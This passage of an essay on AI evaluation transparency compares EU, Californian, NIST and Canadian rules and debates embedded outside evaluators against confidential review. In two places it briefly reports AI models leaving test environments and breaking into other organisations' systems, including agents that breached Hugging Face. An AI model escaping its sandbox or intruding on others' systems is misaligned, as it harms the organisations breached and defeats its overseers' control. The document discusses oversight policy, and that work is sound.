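These samples go to officials. The public gets only a summary of the report, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

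According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the model's performance rather than a flaw in the test, and external validity if the result carries over to real conditions. An evaluation can meet these demanding standards even if its report is confidential, in which case "reproducible" means only that someone with access could repeat the test.

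California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed on September 29, 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

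Developers can redact this material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law concerns catastrophic risk, so it does not require companies to explain ordinary mathematics or coding scores.

### What officials advise

The most detailed American guidance is a NIST draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST released it on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The guidance is voluntary and covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyse and report the results.

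A second draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* by Amironesei and Dunietz, followed in July 2026. According to NIST, the draft covers documentation of models and datasets and lists which fields developers should publish and which they could publish. NIST plans to submit it to a standards organisation, which may change it before adopting it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. When a language model does the scoring, they should also report that model's version and prompt, and how many of its decisions people checked. ISED proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals.

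ISED's advice starts from full transparency but allows exceptions. Like the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, it separates what the public, trusted institutions and the developer should see. It also recommends keeping a large part of each test set private to limit contamination.

NAAIMES, whose ten members include Canada, the EU, the UK and the United States, says that evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring rules during an evaluation should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would help readers see whether evaluators spent more effort on one model than another.

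| Rule or guidance | Status | What the public receives | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | A summary of training content, but no test results | Evaluation results on request |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, for companies that sign it | A summarised report, where necessary | Methods, results and at least five samples per relevant evaluation |
| California's act | Law | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from the developer's own internal use of its models |
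| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Whatever the evaluator decides to publish | No required reports |
| ISED and NAAIMES guidance | Voluntary | Methods, settings and limitations | More sensitive details, in ISED's advice |

None of the rules in the table requires developers to publish complete prompts and completions. The EU code comes closest, but its samples go to the AI Office. A company can therefore follow all of them without giving outsiders enough data to find a faulty answer key or recalculate a score.

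The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but has kept it secret. The White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had completed the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had disclosed neither the text nor the metrics. CBS News reported the same in September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

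The organisation Protect Democracy requested records about the US government's AI evaluation framework and sued to obtain them. The government handed over 132 pages, but according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), they disclosed the framework only "very partly". There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but they do not apply to the general method. If the public does not know what the government measures, it learns little from being told that a model has passed.

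### Is access for outside evaluators enough?

Because the public sees so little, some companies have started letting selected outsiders examine their models and records. The need for such access became clearer in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but notes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

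Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because companies may use the model internally long before then. The risk also depends on the companies' monitoring and procedures. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is becoming such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right about the timing, since testing the final version cannot prevent an incident that happens earlier in development.

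Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on September 12, 2026. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

Rules on access are also vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that the EU code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which weakens their conclusions.

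Better access for outside evaluators would not be enough, because they may still publish little of what they find. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of outside evaluations are useful. An evaluator may spend months inside a company and then publish one sentence saying that the risk is low. Readers would not know what the evaluator had found or whether they had interpreted it correctly.

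#### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Readers could then examine the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the investigators' judgement, though they would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying.

Cotra thinks so little is known about the risk of losing control of AI that the field needs more and better evidence before it can have standards to audit against. An auditor can verify a precise claim, such as the number of correct answers on a test, but companies' claims about loss of control are usually too general to verify, and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk.

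According to Cotra, publication would have three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which is difficult in private because of legal and social barriers between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid development, could help set standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

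Cotra's example is METR's detailed report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR included an appendix on its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as METR's staff can. That may be true of the events the report describes, but if investigators use a language model to search transcripts, readers need the prompts to judge what the search could have missed.

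#### The case for confidential review

Developers' main reasons for confidentiality also apply to raw outputs in general. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, lists trade secrets, controls against misuse and the privacy of people whose data an evaluation may reveal. It suggests that researchers could access models through an online interface, which reduces the first two concerns but also limits what they can examine.

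Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that an evaluator may need to hide held-out test items from the developer, just as the developer hides its model from the evaluator. Publishing everything would expose both the test items and the model.

Confidentiality can also give evaluators access to evidence that would otherwise stay hidden. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their chains of thought. It gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish. The companies might have refused this much access if METR had insisted on publishing everything.

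Under this arrangement, the company under review can keep unfavourable evidence out of the public report. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* objects that evaluators like METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. It would be fairer to make the company give a specific reason for each thing it wants to withhold.

A secure computing environment lets evaluators run agreed tests without taking away the model or the data. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes work of this kind by Google DeepMind and AVERI, an auditing organisation. AVERI's Carly Tryens calls this approach a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". AVERI took no payment for the audit, which removes one possible source of bias. The environment protects both sides' secrets during the test, but someone still has to decide what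 to publish afterwards.

Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some intellectual property, and confidential reviewers already publish some of their findings. The remaining dispute is largely about who decides what to remove and whether readers can tell that anything is missing. Evaluators could publish a list of redactions, with a reason for each, and state whether the hidden material would change the conclusion. California already requires developers to describe the redactions in their own reports, and agreements with outside evaluators could require the same.
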